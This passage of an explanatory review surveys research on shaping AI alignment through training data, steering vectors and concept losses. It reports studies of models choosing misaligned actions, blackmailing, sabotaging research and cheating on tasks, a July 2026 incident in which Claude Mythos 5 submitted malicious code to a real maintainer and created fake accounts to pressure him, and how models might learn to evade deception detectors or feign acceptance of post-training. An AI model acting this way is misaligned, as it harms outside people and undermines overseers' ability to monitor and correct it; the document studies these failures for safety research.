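The markers can only be as accurate as the classifier that assigns them. Minder and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, check 975 documents that Maini and colleagues' classifier had given the highest harm score. Claude agreed with that score for 2.7 per cent of them and judged 61 per cent to be benign. Typical examples of wrongly scored documents were website registration records, spam, source code and chemical safety sheets. The check didn't cover documents that the classifier had rated safe, so it doesn't show how much harmful text the classifier missed.

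Maini and colleagues accepted false alarms so that they would miss less harmful text, and used the higher of two classifiers' scores for each document. Their tag may therefore have meant something closer to "looks suspicious to a classifier" than "harmful". Wrongly tagging a harmless document, such as a safety sheet, does less harm than deleting it, because the model still learns from it. Classifier errors probably do the least harm with written reflections, since the model that writes them reads the text and can treat it as harmless.

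Systematic errors are more serious. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) found that a toxicity classifier flagged tweets in African-American English more often than tweets in white-aligned English, and that detoxification made models' performance on African-American English lag further behind. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) traced the problem to the training data for such classifiers, in which the toxic label is correlated with African-American English and with words such as "gay" and "Muslim".

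Conditional training would avoid part of this harm, because the flagged text stays in the corpus and the model can still learn to read African-American English. But if the scorer puts a bad marker before many ordinary sentences in that dialect, a model that is always prompted with the good marker will tend not to write in it. The model may also treat a user's dialect as a sign that bad text will follow.

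*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that several methods of adjusting the classifier did little to prevent biased behaviour, and that correcting the labels in its training data worked better. For conditional training, developers need to correct those labels before the classifier marks the corpus, because the model would otherwise learn the classifier's bias throughout pretraining.

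## Training documents that describe how AI systems behave

Developers don't need a classifier to judge training text that they write themselves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried to shape a model's behaviour with ordinary documents about AI systems, without good or bad markers or any other labels. They trained their models with only the usual next-token loss and changed only what the training text contained about AI.

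### Versions of the same corpus

The models had 6.9 billion parameters. They trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in mid-training, on 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents. Tice and colleagues compared four versions of this text:

- The unfiltered version contained whatever the web happens to contain about AI.
- The filtered version lacked most discussion of AI. A list of terms flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data, and the team filled the gap by repeating other documents.
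- The misaligned version added synthetic documents in which an AI system misbehaves. They made up about 1 per cent of the tokens.
- The aligned version added the same amount of text in which an AI system faces similar situations and behaves well.

The test has 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI system designing its successor can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the system's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety and 1,503 from a textbook. Other language models then wrote the synthetic documents, in forms such as news reports, research papers and stories. Each question from the articles and podcasts had about 2,800 documents of each kind describing a similar situation, while the textbook questions had none.

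The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. "At the end" means during an extra billion tokens after mid-training, half of them synthetic.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% |
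| Misaligned documents at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% |
| Aligned documents in mid-training only | 6.0% | 4.3% | 24.2% |
| Aligned documents at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15.2% |

Aligned documents lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent, far more than filtering did. Tice and colleagues asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50 per cent. At 45 per cent, the unfiltered model barely preferred either action, and it also had the strongest bias towards one answer position. The aligned documents therefore made a nearly indifferent model choose consistently, which is a smaller change than reversing a consistent preference for misaligned actions.

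### Adding the documents late

Before post-training, documents added at the end had the largest effect, even though that run used only 500 million tokens of them and the run that included them throughout used 5.5 billion. After post-training, the two models scored within 2 points of each other. Developers could therefore try the method on an existing model without repeating pretraining. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, however, reflections added late did not improve choices on moral dilemmas. The two studies used different material and tests, and Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so the best time to add such text remains uncertain.

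The documents did not make training more data-efficient. Average accuracy on seven capability benchmarks fell from 49 per cent to 45 per cent when aligned documents were included throughout training, and to 47 per cent when they were added late in training. Much of the larger drop came from two tests, ARC-Easy (85 to 74) and PIQA (66 to 55). Accuracy also fell, to 46 per cent, with misaligned documents throughout, so the aligned documents' depiction of good behaviour probably did not cause the drop. The team had also reshuffled the data for these runs, which may account for part of it.

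### What remains after later training

All the models had the same post-training, first on about 2 million conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. After it, the gap between the unfiltered and aligned models was 22 points, down from 36. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34 per cent for the unfiltered model and 9 per cent for the aligned one.

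The aligned model got slightly worse during post-training. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety examples in post-training, which mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, whereas the documents concerned deception and the pursuit of power. If so, the comparison favoured the documents. OLMo-2-7B, an open model trained without these documents, chose the misaligned action 17 per cent of the time, or 8 per cent with the same instruction. Its pretraining differed in other ways too, but its score shows that a model can do well on the test without the documents.

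One argument for intervening in pretraining is that its effects last longer. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites evidence that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining is much more robust. On that view, training on harmless tasks should pull a model back towards its state before post-training. Tice and colleagues tested this with 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, and no model reverted. They had earlier reported reversion in a much smaller test, but withdrew the finding. The effects of the documents and of post-training both survived, so the result doesn't show that pretraining is more durable.

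The aligned documents did not, however, consistently protect the models against harmful fine-tuning. The team trained the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. This narrow training made all four models behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment.

### Expectations about AI systems

Tice and colleagues propose that a model learns what AI systems tend to do from training documents that describe them. When a prompt begins "You are an AI assistant", the model predicts what such a system would do next, and that prediction becomes the model's behaviour. They call the resulting mixture of good and bad behaviour the alignment prior.

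The model is averaging over possible sources, as it does on an unlabelled prompt. Suppose it has learned about two AI characters, one that chooses the misaligned action 5 per cent of the time and another that chooses it 85 per cent of the time. If the model assigns them equal probability, it chooses the misaligned action 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 85 = 45 per cent of the time. If the aligned documents reduce the probability of the second character to 5 per cent, the rate falls to 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 85 = 9 per cent.

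Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found some support for this account in *Teaching Claude Why*. In a scenario where an AI system could sabotage research, Claude Sonnet 4 did so more often when the system had a name other than Claude, as if its safety training applied only to the Claude character. Training a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced misbehaviour, although the stories weren't written to resemble the tests. However, models trained on documents about Claude's values gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", so they had not fully applied the descriptions of Claude to themselves.

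Some of Tice and colleagues' results are harder to explain if training text simply sets a model's expectations of how AI systems behave. The model that read misaligned documents throughout pretraining should then have behaved worse than the unfiltered model, but after post-training it misbehaved less often (27 against 35 per cent). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure makes bad behaviour easier for post-training to target, as *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* found for toxicity. Stories about kind and loyal AI companions should also have improved the model's expectations, but they improved its behaviour far less than the documents written around the test scenarios did.

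### Or did the model learn the questions?

A more mundane explanation is that the model learned which option it was expected to choose in this kind of question. The documents were built from the article questions, and mid-training included a billion tokens of multiple-choice practice. In each question, one option is obviously the good one. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1 per cent of the time when told to be harmless, and 99 per cent of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would.

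The textbook questions show that the model didn't just memorise answers to particular scenarios. But it could still have learned a broader pattern, because a single language model wrote both sets of questions in the same format and on similar subjects. For example, it could have learned that AI systems defer to their developers in any story where they must choose between their own power and their developers' wishes. That would be a real expectation about AI systems, but it might apply only to text resembling such a story. A personality test also suggested that the effect was narrow. The aligned documents lowered some scores for manipulative and callous answers but barely changed traits such as agreeableness, and post-training removed most of the differences.

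The most informative test is in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026. OpenAI took a pretrained model the size of its o4-mini and trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents, another on the same amount of their misaligned documents, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason, using supervised examples and reinforcement learning (which rewards the model for correct answers) on mathematics, code and similar problems. OpenAI left out safety training so that it wouldn't mask the effect of the documents.

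The three models ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, with smaller gaps on the textbook questions. In conversations, the aligned and misaligned versions scored about the same on most tests, and both did as well as or better than the model that had read neither set of documents. The misaligned version scored higher on a test of concern for human well-being, while the aligned version was less likely to blackmail. The averages didn't differ significantly on tasks where the model acted on its own, such as programming problems it could pass only by cheating.

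These results favour the narrower reading, since the effect shrank as the tests became less like the documents. They don't settle the matter, because OpenAI added the documents at only one point in training, mixed in no other text and may have used too few of them. OpenAI also suggests that both kinds of document helped in conversation by making alignment a more prominent topic. If so, the AI characters' behaviour would matter less than the fact that the text discussed alignment.

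### Is pretraining a minority influence?

Before Tice and colleagues published, the AI Futures Project had responded, in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, to people who feared that its scenario of an AI takeover, *AI 2027*, would help to bring one about. Tice and colleagues later drew some of their test questions from that scenario. The AI Futures Project called pretraining "a minority influence" on a model's alignment. It pointed out that Claude 4 mostly behaves like the assistant that Anthropic trained it to be, not like a robot from science fiction, and that even its unintended habits, such as flattery, seem to come from what post-training rewarded. It also expected reasoning training to use a growing share of computation and therefore to influence values more, though it said it knew of no formal argument linking the two.

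The AI Futures Project concludes that predictions about how AI systems will behave become self-fulfilling only when the text is very prominent and little later training opposes it. Its main evidence is an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude models on documents describing Claude as a habitual cheat on its training tasks. The models cheated more, but every kind of post-training that addressed behaviour removed most of the tendency.

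In the comments, one reader objected that post-training can't cover every situation, and that a model may fall back on characters from its pretraining text in unfamiliar ones. The reader cited a chatbot that encouraged a user's delusions, much as a false friend in a novel might. The AI Futures Project replied that flattery comes mostly from human raters who prefer friendly answers, and asked why chatbots don't equally imitate the many insulting characters in literature. The reader accepted this but maintained that pretraining could still determine how a flattering model behaves in other ways. Another reader worried that a capable model might pretend to accept post-training to protect goals it learned in pretraining. The AI Futures Project replied that a model could do this only if it could already pursue goals by the end of pretraining. It expects that ability to come from later training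 on tasks, which would mostly replace the earlier goals, but conceded that there could be complications.

Later evidence partly supports both sides. OpenAI's results look close to what the AI Futures Project would have predicted. But Tice and colleagues found an effect that lasted through post-training when the documents were only 1 per cent of the text, though their post-training included no reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests, and blamed gaps in safety training. In their account, that training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, so the model fell back on its pretrained expectations when it used tools. This explanation is close to the first reader's objection. The influence of pretraining probably depends less on its share of computation than on how well later training covers the situation the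 model is in.

None of this is a strong reason to stop writing about misalignment. One more article is a tiny part of a corpus, and the AI Futures Project notes that developers who worry about such text can filter it or add better examples. As with toxic text, the drawback of filtering is that the model may not understand what it has never read about. Tice and colleagues say their filtered model was probably ignorant of the relevant considerations, and its answers on the personality test were closer to random. In their aligned documents, the AI system often considers the harmful option before rejecting it, so the model learns about both kinds of behaviour. Adding these documents to a filtered corpus instead of an unfiltered one lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 9 to 4 per cent before post-training, but made little difference afterwards. Tice and colleagues would still consider removing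 some material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

### Documents that explain intended values

Other developers have written documents that explain the values a model should have, instead of only showing AI systems behaving well. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, together with stories about admirable AI characters. In their best version, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. OpenAI's reinforcement learning was not aimed at harmlessness, which may be one reason the two companies' results differ.

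They also tested the effect of including reasons as well as actions, this time in conversations rather than documents. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant declined to do something unethical lowered misbehaviour in similar scenarios only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included a discussion of the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of 3 million tokens, in which the assistant advised users on their own dilemmas, did at least as well, and did better on a broader assessment of behaviour.

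Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) compare documents and examples more directly in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They re-evaluated published models from an earlier project, which had trained on documents explaining a set of intended values and then on nearly 10,000 examples of a model applying them. The figures show how often the models took harmful actions in simulated workplaces.

| Model | Neither | Examples only | Documents, then examples |
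|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67% | 48% | 3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 14% | 11% |

The documents made a large difference to one model and a small one to the other. Their effect was also fragile. When Baines and colleagues trained their own version of Qwen2.5 and reversed 2 per cent of the examples, the rate rose from 6 to 31 per cent. That was still much better than the 65 per cent without documents, but reversing 20 per cent of the examples returned the model to its original level.

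A good result after both kinds of training doesn't prove that the documents changed what the model learned from the examples. The documents might have had the same effect alone. To separate the two, Baines and colleagues calculated

T(documents and examples) − T(examples) − T(documents) + T(neither)

where T is the strength of the intended trait. They applied this to documents that tied a liking for cream cheese either to affordability or to America, followed by examples of liking cream cheese. A positive value means that the documents influenced how the model generalised from the examples. Across six models and two values, six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero.

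The main experiments used an invented world in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter based on fairness, and others on documents about dispatchers who minimise cost. All then trained on 8,192 examples in which both rules gave the same answer, so the examples alone couldn't have taught a preference for either rule. When the rules later gave different answers, a 110-billion-parameter model that had trained on 190 million tokens about the charter followed it 90 per cent of the time.

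Replacing just 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheaper crew reduced this to 13 per cent. In conversation, the model still described the charter accurately and endorsed it about as often as before, so its stated values no longer predicted its choices well.

In another experiment, Baines and colleagues used examples that always followed the charter but left out two of its seven deciding rules. The documents raised compliance with those two rules from 19 to 53 per cent in the largest model, and from 26 to 37 per cent in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gains shrank when the team replaced the documents' worked cases of these rules with the same number of tokens of general description. So documents generalised better than examples alone, but part of their effect came from the worked cases they contained. This gives developers less reason to hope that explaining values will cover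 behaviour nobody has demonstrated.

Reinforcement learning weakened the effect further. In a 26-billion-parameter model, the charter documents raised compliance by 34 points after supervised examples but by 8 after reinforcement learning. When the model reasoned before answering, it sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheaper crew. Most of these results come from a single training run in one artificial setting, and Baines and colleagues acknowledge that developers of leading models may have better methods.

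### Comparing labels with documents at equal cost

None of these studies shows whether labels would be a better use of the same resources. A fair experiment would train two models using one list of intended values. The first would train on web text labeled to show whether any AI system it describes acts according to the list. The second would train on unlabeled web text plus new documents written from the list.

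The cost has to include labelling and writing as well as training. By the usual rule of thumb, adding D_doc tokens of documents takes

D_doc × (2 · N_writer + 6 · N_student)

operations, and labelling D_lab tokens takes D_lab × 2 · N_labeller, where each N is a number of parameters. Tice and colleagues added 5 billion tokens of documents to the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter student. If a 32-billion-parameter model had written them all, the total would be about 5.3 × 10²⁰ operations. Their filter flagged about 46.5 billion tokens of text as related to AI. For the same computation, a model with about 5.7 billion parameters could label all of it. (This ignores the prompts, any reasoning by the writer and the few tokens that the markers add.)

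Developers would need two controls, one with shuffled markers in place of the labels and one with equally long neutral documents about AI in place of the added text. They could also train a model on both labels and documents, with half the budget for each, to see whether the two complement each other. They would have to test the labelled model with and without its good marker.

All the models would then get the same post-training, including reinforcement learning, with examples covering only some of the listed values. The tests should use conversations and long tasks written by a different author, not multiple-choice questions derived from the documents, and should focus on the values the examples left out. Repeating the tests after fine-tuning with 2 per cent contrary examples would show which method's effects are harder to overturn. At Tice and colleagues' estimate of $35,000 per model,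 three runs of each of the six versions (including an untreated baseline and the two controls) would cost about $630,000, excluding labelling and writing.

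## Whether shaping internal directions changes what a model chooses to do

Documents and markers influence a model only through the text it reads. In concept ablation fine-tuning and preventative steering, researchers instead alter a model's internal directions during training and then measure how it behaves. Both methods start from a finished assistant and train it a little further on flawed data, so neither is pretraining. They still offer the most direct evidence on whether controlling a representation also controls behaviour.

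### Removing a direction while the model learns

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) developed concept ablation fine-tuning to prevent emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned two open models, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral, on code with hidden security flaws. Ordinary fine-tuning on such code also causes models to give some malicious answers to everyday questions.

The researchers first looked for directions in the models' activations that seemed related to the unwanted behaviour, judging each by the texts that activated it most, so they were labelling directions instead of passages. During fine-tuning only, they removed the part of each activation that lay along a chosen direction, using the formula with which Fraser and Wielopolski suppressed red. Because the removed part never reaches later layers, moving an activation along that direction can't lower the loss.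 The gradient therefore doesn't train earlier layers to do so, and the model has to learn the flawed code in some other way.

Casademunt and colleagues report a roughly tenfold reduction in misaligned answers, with no loss of performance on the coding task. The reason the method works is less clear, because it both removes the direction from the input to later layers and blocks the gradient along it. When they tested the two effects separately, removing the direction worked almost as well as the full method in one model and not at all in the other, where blocking the gradient alone recovered most of the benefit.

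### Supplying the direction so that the weights need not learn it

Preventative steering does the reverse. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Persona Vectors*, a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme. They had a model answer questions with and without a trait such as malice, averaged its activations over each set of answers, and took the difference as the trait's vector v. During fine-tuning on flawed data, they added this vector, with strength ε, to each activation h at one layer:

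h̃ = h + εv

They removed the vector v once training was over. A small example shows how adding a trait during training can prevent the model from learning it. Suppose a model predicts the flawed answers best when its activation has 2 units of v, and it starts with none. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce the 2 units, and the trait stays. If the training software supplies the 2 units, the weights don't need to produce any, and the trait disappears when the vector is removed. If the software supplies 3, the weights learn to produce −1, so the finished model shows less of the trait than it did at the start.

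In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) found this reversal in real gradients. Training on malicious answers normally pushed the activations further along the vector for "evil", and adding the vector reversed that push. When they forced this part of the gradient to be positive or negative, the model acquired more or less of the trait, as expected. But removing this part only weakened the protection, so the small example can't fully explain it.

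The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A judge model scored its answers to 20 open-ended questions from 0 to 100 for malice. After fine-tuning on strongly malicious answers, the model scored 91.7 without preventative steering and 33.3 with it. On milder data, the scores were 34.3 and 1.3. Steering with a random vector of the same length left 98 per cent of the trait in place, so the effect depended on the vector's direction. After further training, a model that was already malicious scored 61 points lower with preventative steering than without it.

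To test whether preventative steering also blocks harmless learning, Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious answers in capital letters, a habit the model should still pick up if the method is selective. Without steering, the model wrote 99 per cent of its text in capitals. Steering at the strength used above reduced this to 51 per cent, and stronger settings blocked nearly all of both the malice and the capitals.

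General knowledge seems to decline much less. In a preliminary check, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on correct medical answers while adding a strong "evil" vector. The model scored 72.3 on MMLU, compared with 68.8 after ordinary fine-tuning and 72.4 before fine-tuning. Both fine-tuned versions reduced their error rate on the medical material from 12 to 4 per cent. Chen and Arditi (2025) later recommended the method for preserving MMLU scores in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*.

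### A direction can affect more than its name suggests

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a stable MMLU score means nothing else has changed. They fine-tuned three assistants on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, which raised the trait to 89–100 per cent. They then repeated the training with preventative steering and measured how often harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, succeeded.

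| Model and trait | Trait remaining with strongest steering | Harmful requests that succeeded, no steering | Harmful requests that succeeded, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
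| Qwen2.5-14B, hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The hallucination vector changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. MMLU scores for any one model and trait varied by no more than 2.1 points as the vector's strength increased, so they did not reveal this side effect. The side effect was mostly desirable in these runs, but with the sycophancy vector, the largest model's compliance with unsafe requests on another test rose from 42 to 59 per cent.

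Tang and colleagues ran each setting once. They also note that the hallucinated answers had weakened refusals, so steering may mainly have prevented that weakening. Either way, a vector named after one trait can affect another, and developers who reserve a direction for a named concept would have to test for effects on other traits too.

Steering along internal directions may not be the best way to control fine-tuning. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared five defences, including preventative steering with an "evil" vector. The best overall was mixing in ordinary instruction data, using examples that an aligned and a misaligned model predicted very differently.

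### The same idea with words instead of vectors

Inoculation prompting replaces the vector with an instruction. Developers fine-tune the model on flawed answers with a prompt that asks for the flaw, then omit the prompt when people use the model. This is a form of conditioning, like putting a "bad" marker before harmful text. In Grant and colleagues' tests, a single fixed prompt kept sycophancy to an average of 5.6, compared with 94.1 without the prompt.

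Unrelated prompts did little, and neutral instructions left 95 per cent of the malice in place. But with MeCo, random strings worked as well as website names, probably because a string can acquire a meaning over billions of tokens of pretraining, whereas a short fine-tuning run depends on meanings the model has already learned. Preventative steering has the same limitation, because researchers extract the vector from a model that already represents the trait, and a model at the start of pretraining does not.

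The closest equivalent to preventative steering in pretraining is the early phase of Steerling-8B's training, when the software fed in the vectors of the correct concepts. But Steerling-8B later had to supply those vectors itself, so it learned to produce the concepts, whereas preventative steering is meant to keep the model from learning the trait.

A trait that seems to have gone may also return in some contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that after common remedies, including inoculation prompting, bad behaviour can return when a prompt resembles the training data. It did not test preventative steering. *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation* put the inoculation prompt back during testing and found less sycophancy after preventative steering than after inoculation. Tests of a disposition therefore need to include both prompts that resemble the training data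 and prompts that don't.

### Why a concept loss leaves the choice open

Both methods use directions that researchers picked because of their link to behaviour. A concept loss has no such link built in, because it rewards the network for recognising that a passage is deceptive or harmful, whatever the network does with that information.

Suppose a model computes k, the probability that an action is harmful, and its inclination to take the action is

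s = u − w · k

where u is how much the action would help with the task and w is how much recognised harm counts against it. The model acts with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). For an action labelled *harmful*, the concept loss is −log k, and w doesn't appear in it. Training on this loss alone therefore improves k and leaves w wherever it was.

| | Recognised harm, k | Weight on harm, w | Concept loss | Chance of acting when u = 2 |
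|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises harm and avoids it | 0.95 | 5 | 0.05 | 6% |
| Recognises harm and mostly ignores it | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 82% |
| Would avoid harm but fails to recognise it | 0.10 | 5 | 2.30 | 82% |

A probe for harm would give the models in the top two rows the same score. In a real network the two quantities share weights, so better recognition might change behaviour indirectly, but the loss doesn't determine in which direction. A model could have a negative w and seek out what it recognises as harmful.

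### A model that called the attack harmful and attacked

An incident in July 2026 let researchers compare a leading model's judgements with its actions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network in a hacking exercise, with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

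During the attack, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated "persona" in the exercise. If it sincerely believed the target was fictional, it had failed to recognize that the target was real. In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether it believed this by replaying the run from just before the model submitted the code (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*).

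On long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's history with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns on a simulated internet or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

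After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour didn't change. With all 16 edits, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting preparation as well as execution. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between what models said and what they did depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, there was clear evidence of a gap in just three models, all from Anthropic. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but it reasoned more often that it might be in a test of its alignment, so its restraint is hard to interpret.

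The models' written reasoning suggests that they often failed to recognise the potential for real harm during the task itself. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than the other models, and every invalid argument the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files.

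Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but they had no access to the training process and describe their evidence as indirect.

They also ran 100 new simulated scenarios to see whether the incident was a fluke. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. When it didn't try, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. Opus 5 tried in 1 per cent of runs, and when it didn't, its reasoning was mostly about harm or the limits of the task. These reasons reflect the models' dispositions more closely than their answers about harm do.

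### What the replay implies for concept labels

There is no indication that Anthropic trained Mythos 5 with concept labels, so the replay doesn't test such training. But it does show that a model can correctly identify an action as harmful, which is the ability concept labels train, and still take that action.

The replay measured words and actions, not activations, so it can't settle which row of the table Mythos 5 belongs in. The model's answers to direct questions suggest a high k and a low w. But k may be high when somebody asks about harm and low during a difficult task, in which case the weight on harm, w, could be adequate. Measuring a harm concept's activation at the moment of attack would help to distinguish these two explanations, and would be easier in a model with named concepts.

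If the concept fails to activate during long tasks, labels on many kinds of text might make it activate more reliably, though web passages are very different from a model's own work on a hacking exercise. Better recognition won't help if the concept is already active and the model attacks anyway.

Later training could also undo a concept that does restrain behaviour. Suppose reinforcement learning rewards a model for finishing tasks, including some where the quickest route is harmful. Raising s on those tasks means lowering w, lowering k, or both, so the model may learn to give harm less weight or to stop recognising it. If the concept has no influence on behaviour (w = 0), changing k does not affect the reward, so this training does not push k to change. A harm score that stays accurate through post-training is therefore poor evidence that the concept influences behaviour.

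### Can training on internals make them misleading?

In Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, the named concepts contribute to each token's score, and steering them changes the text. The forum objection was that such training might make the model look interpretable without its concepts affecting its decisions, which is too strong if taken literally. But a concept can affect the next word without causing the decision behind it. Suppose a model falsely reports that a program has passed its tests. The concepts *software testing* and *reassurance* might accurately account for every word of the report, while whatever made it false could lie in earlier layers, where no concept has a name. Because the labels describe how text reads, they would not distinguish a false report from a true one that reads the same.

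People have raised a similar worry about anchoring, that training on a model's internals pushes the model to disguise them. Fraser and Wielopolski reply that their loss only encourages the network to represent red, if it does so at all, in a particular place, and doesn't penalise it for representing any concept. They expect this placement to make the concept easier to learn, so they see no pressure to hide it.

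Rewarding a concept's presence has a different effect from penalising its detection. A loss of −log k on passages labelled *deceptive*, where k is the score for deception, rewards the network for making deception easy to read. Suppose developers then use the same score as a detector and penalise the model whenever its own output triggers it. If deceiving earns a reward of 1, detection carries a penalty of 2 and the detector catches 90 per cent of cases, deception earns 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 on average, which is worse than the 0 earned by honesty. But if the model changes its representation so that the detector catches only 10 per cent, deception earns 0.8 on average. The penalty can therefore teach the model either to stop deceiving or to deceive in a form the detector misses. Researchers have seen both outcomes when training models against detectors.

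The reply is convincing for the basic anchor but less so for the version that makes deletion selective. That version also pushes every example away from the reserved direction. Very few red examples have labels, so most of them are only pushed away. Training therefore somewhat favours representing red elsewhere. Deletion still worked in the colour model, but a language model has far more places where a second copy of a concept could form.

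Ordinary concept losses can also penalise the network for detecting deception, because they push the score down on passages without the label, including deceptive passages that the annotator missed. The network therefore becomes least sensitive to the kind of deception in those passages.

How developers use the concept later also matters. If they pretrain a model to recognise deception and then penalise high *deception* scores in post-training, they punish the model for detecting deception, which pretraining had rewarded. To keep the score useful as a monitor, they would have to leave it out of the reward and train against deception by other means, such as checking whether the model's reports are true.
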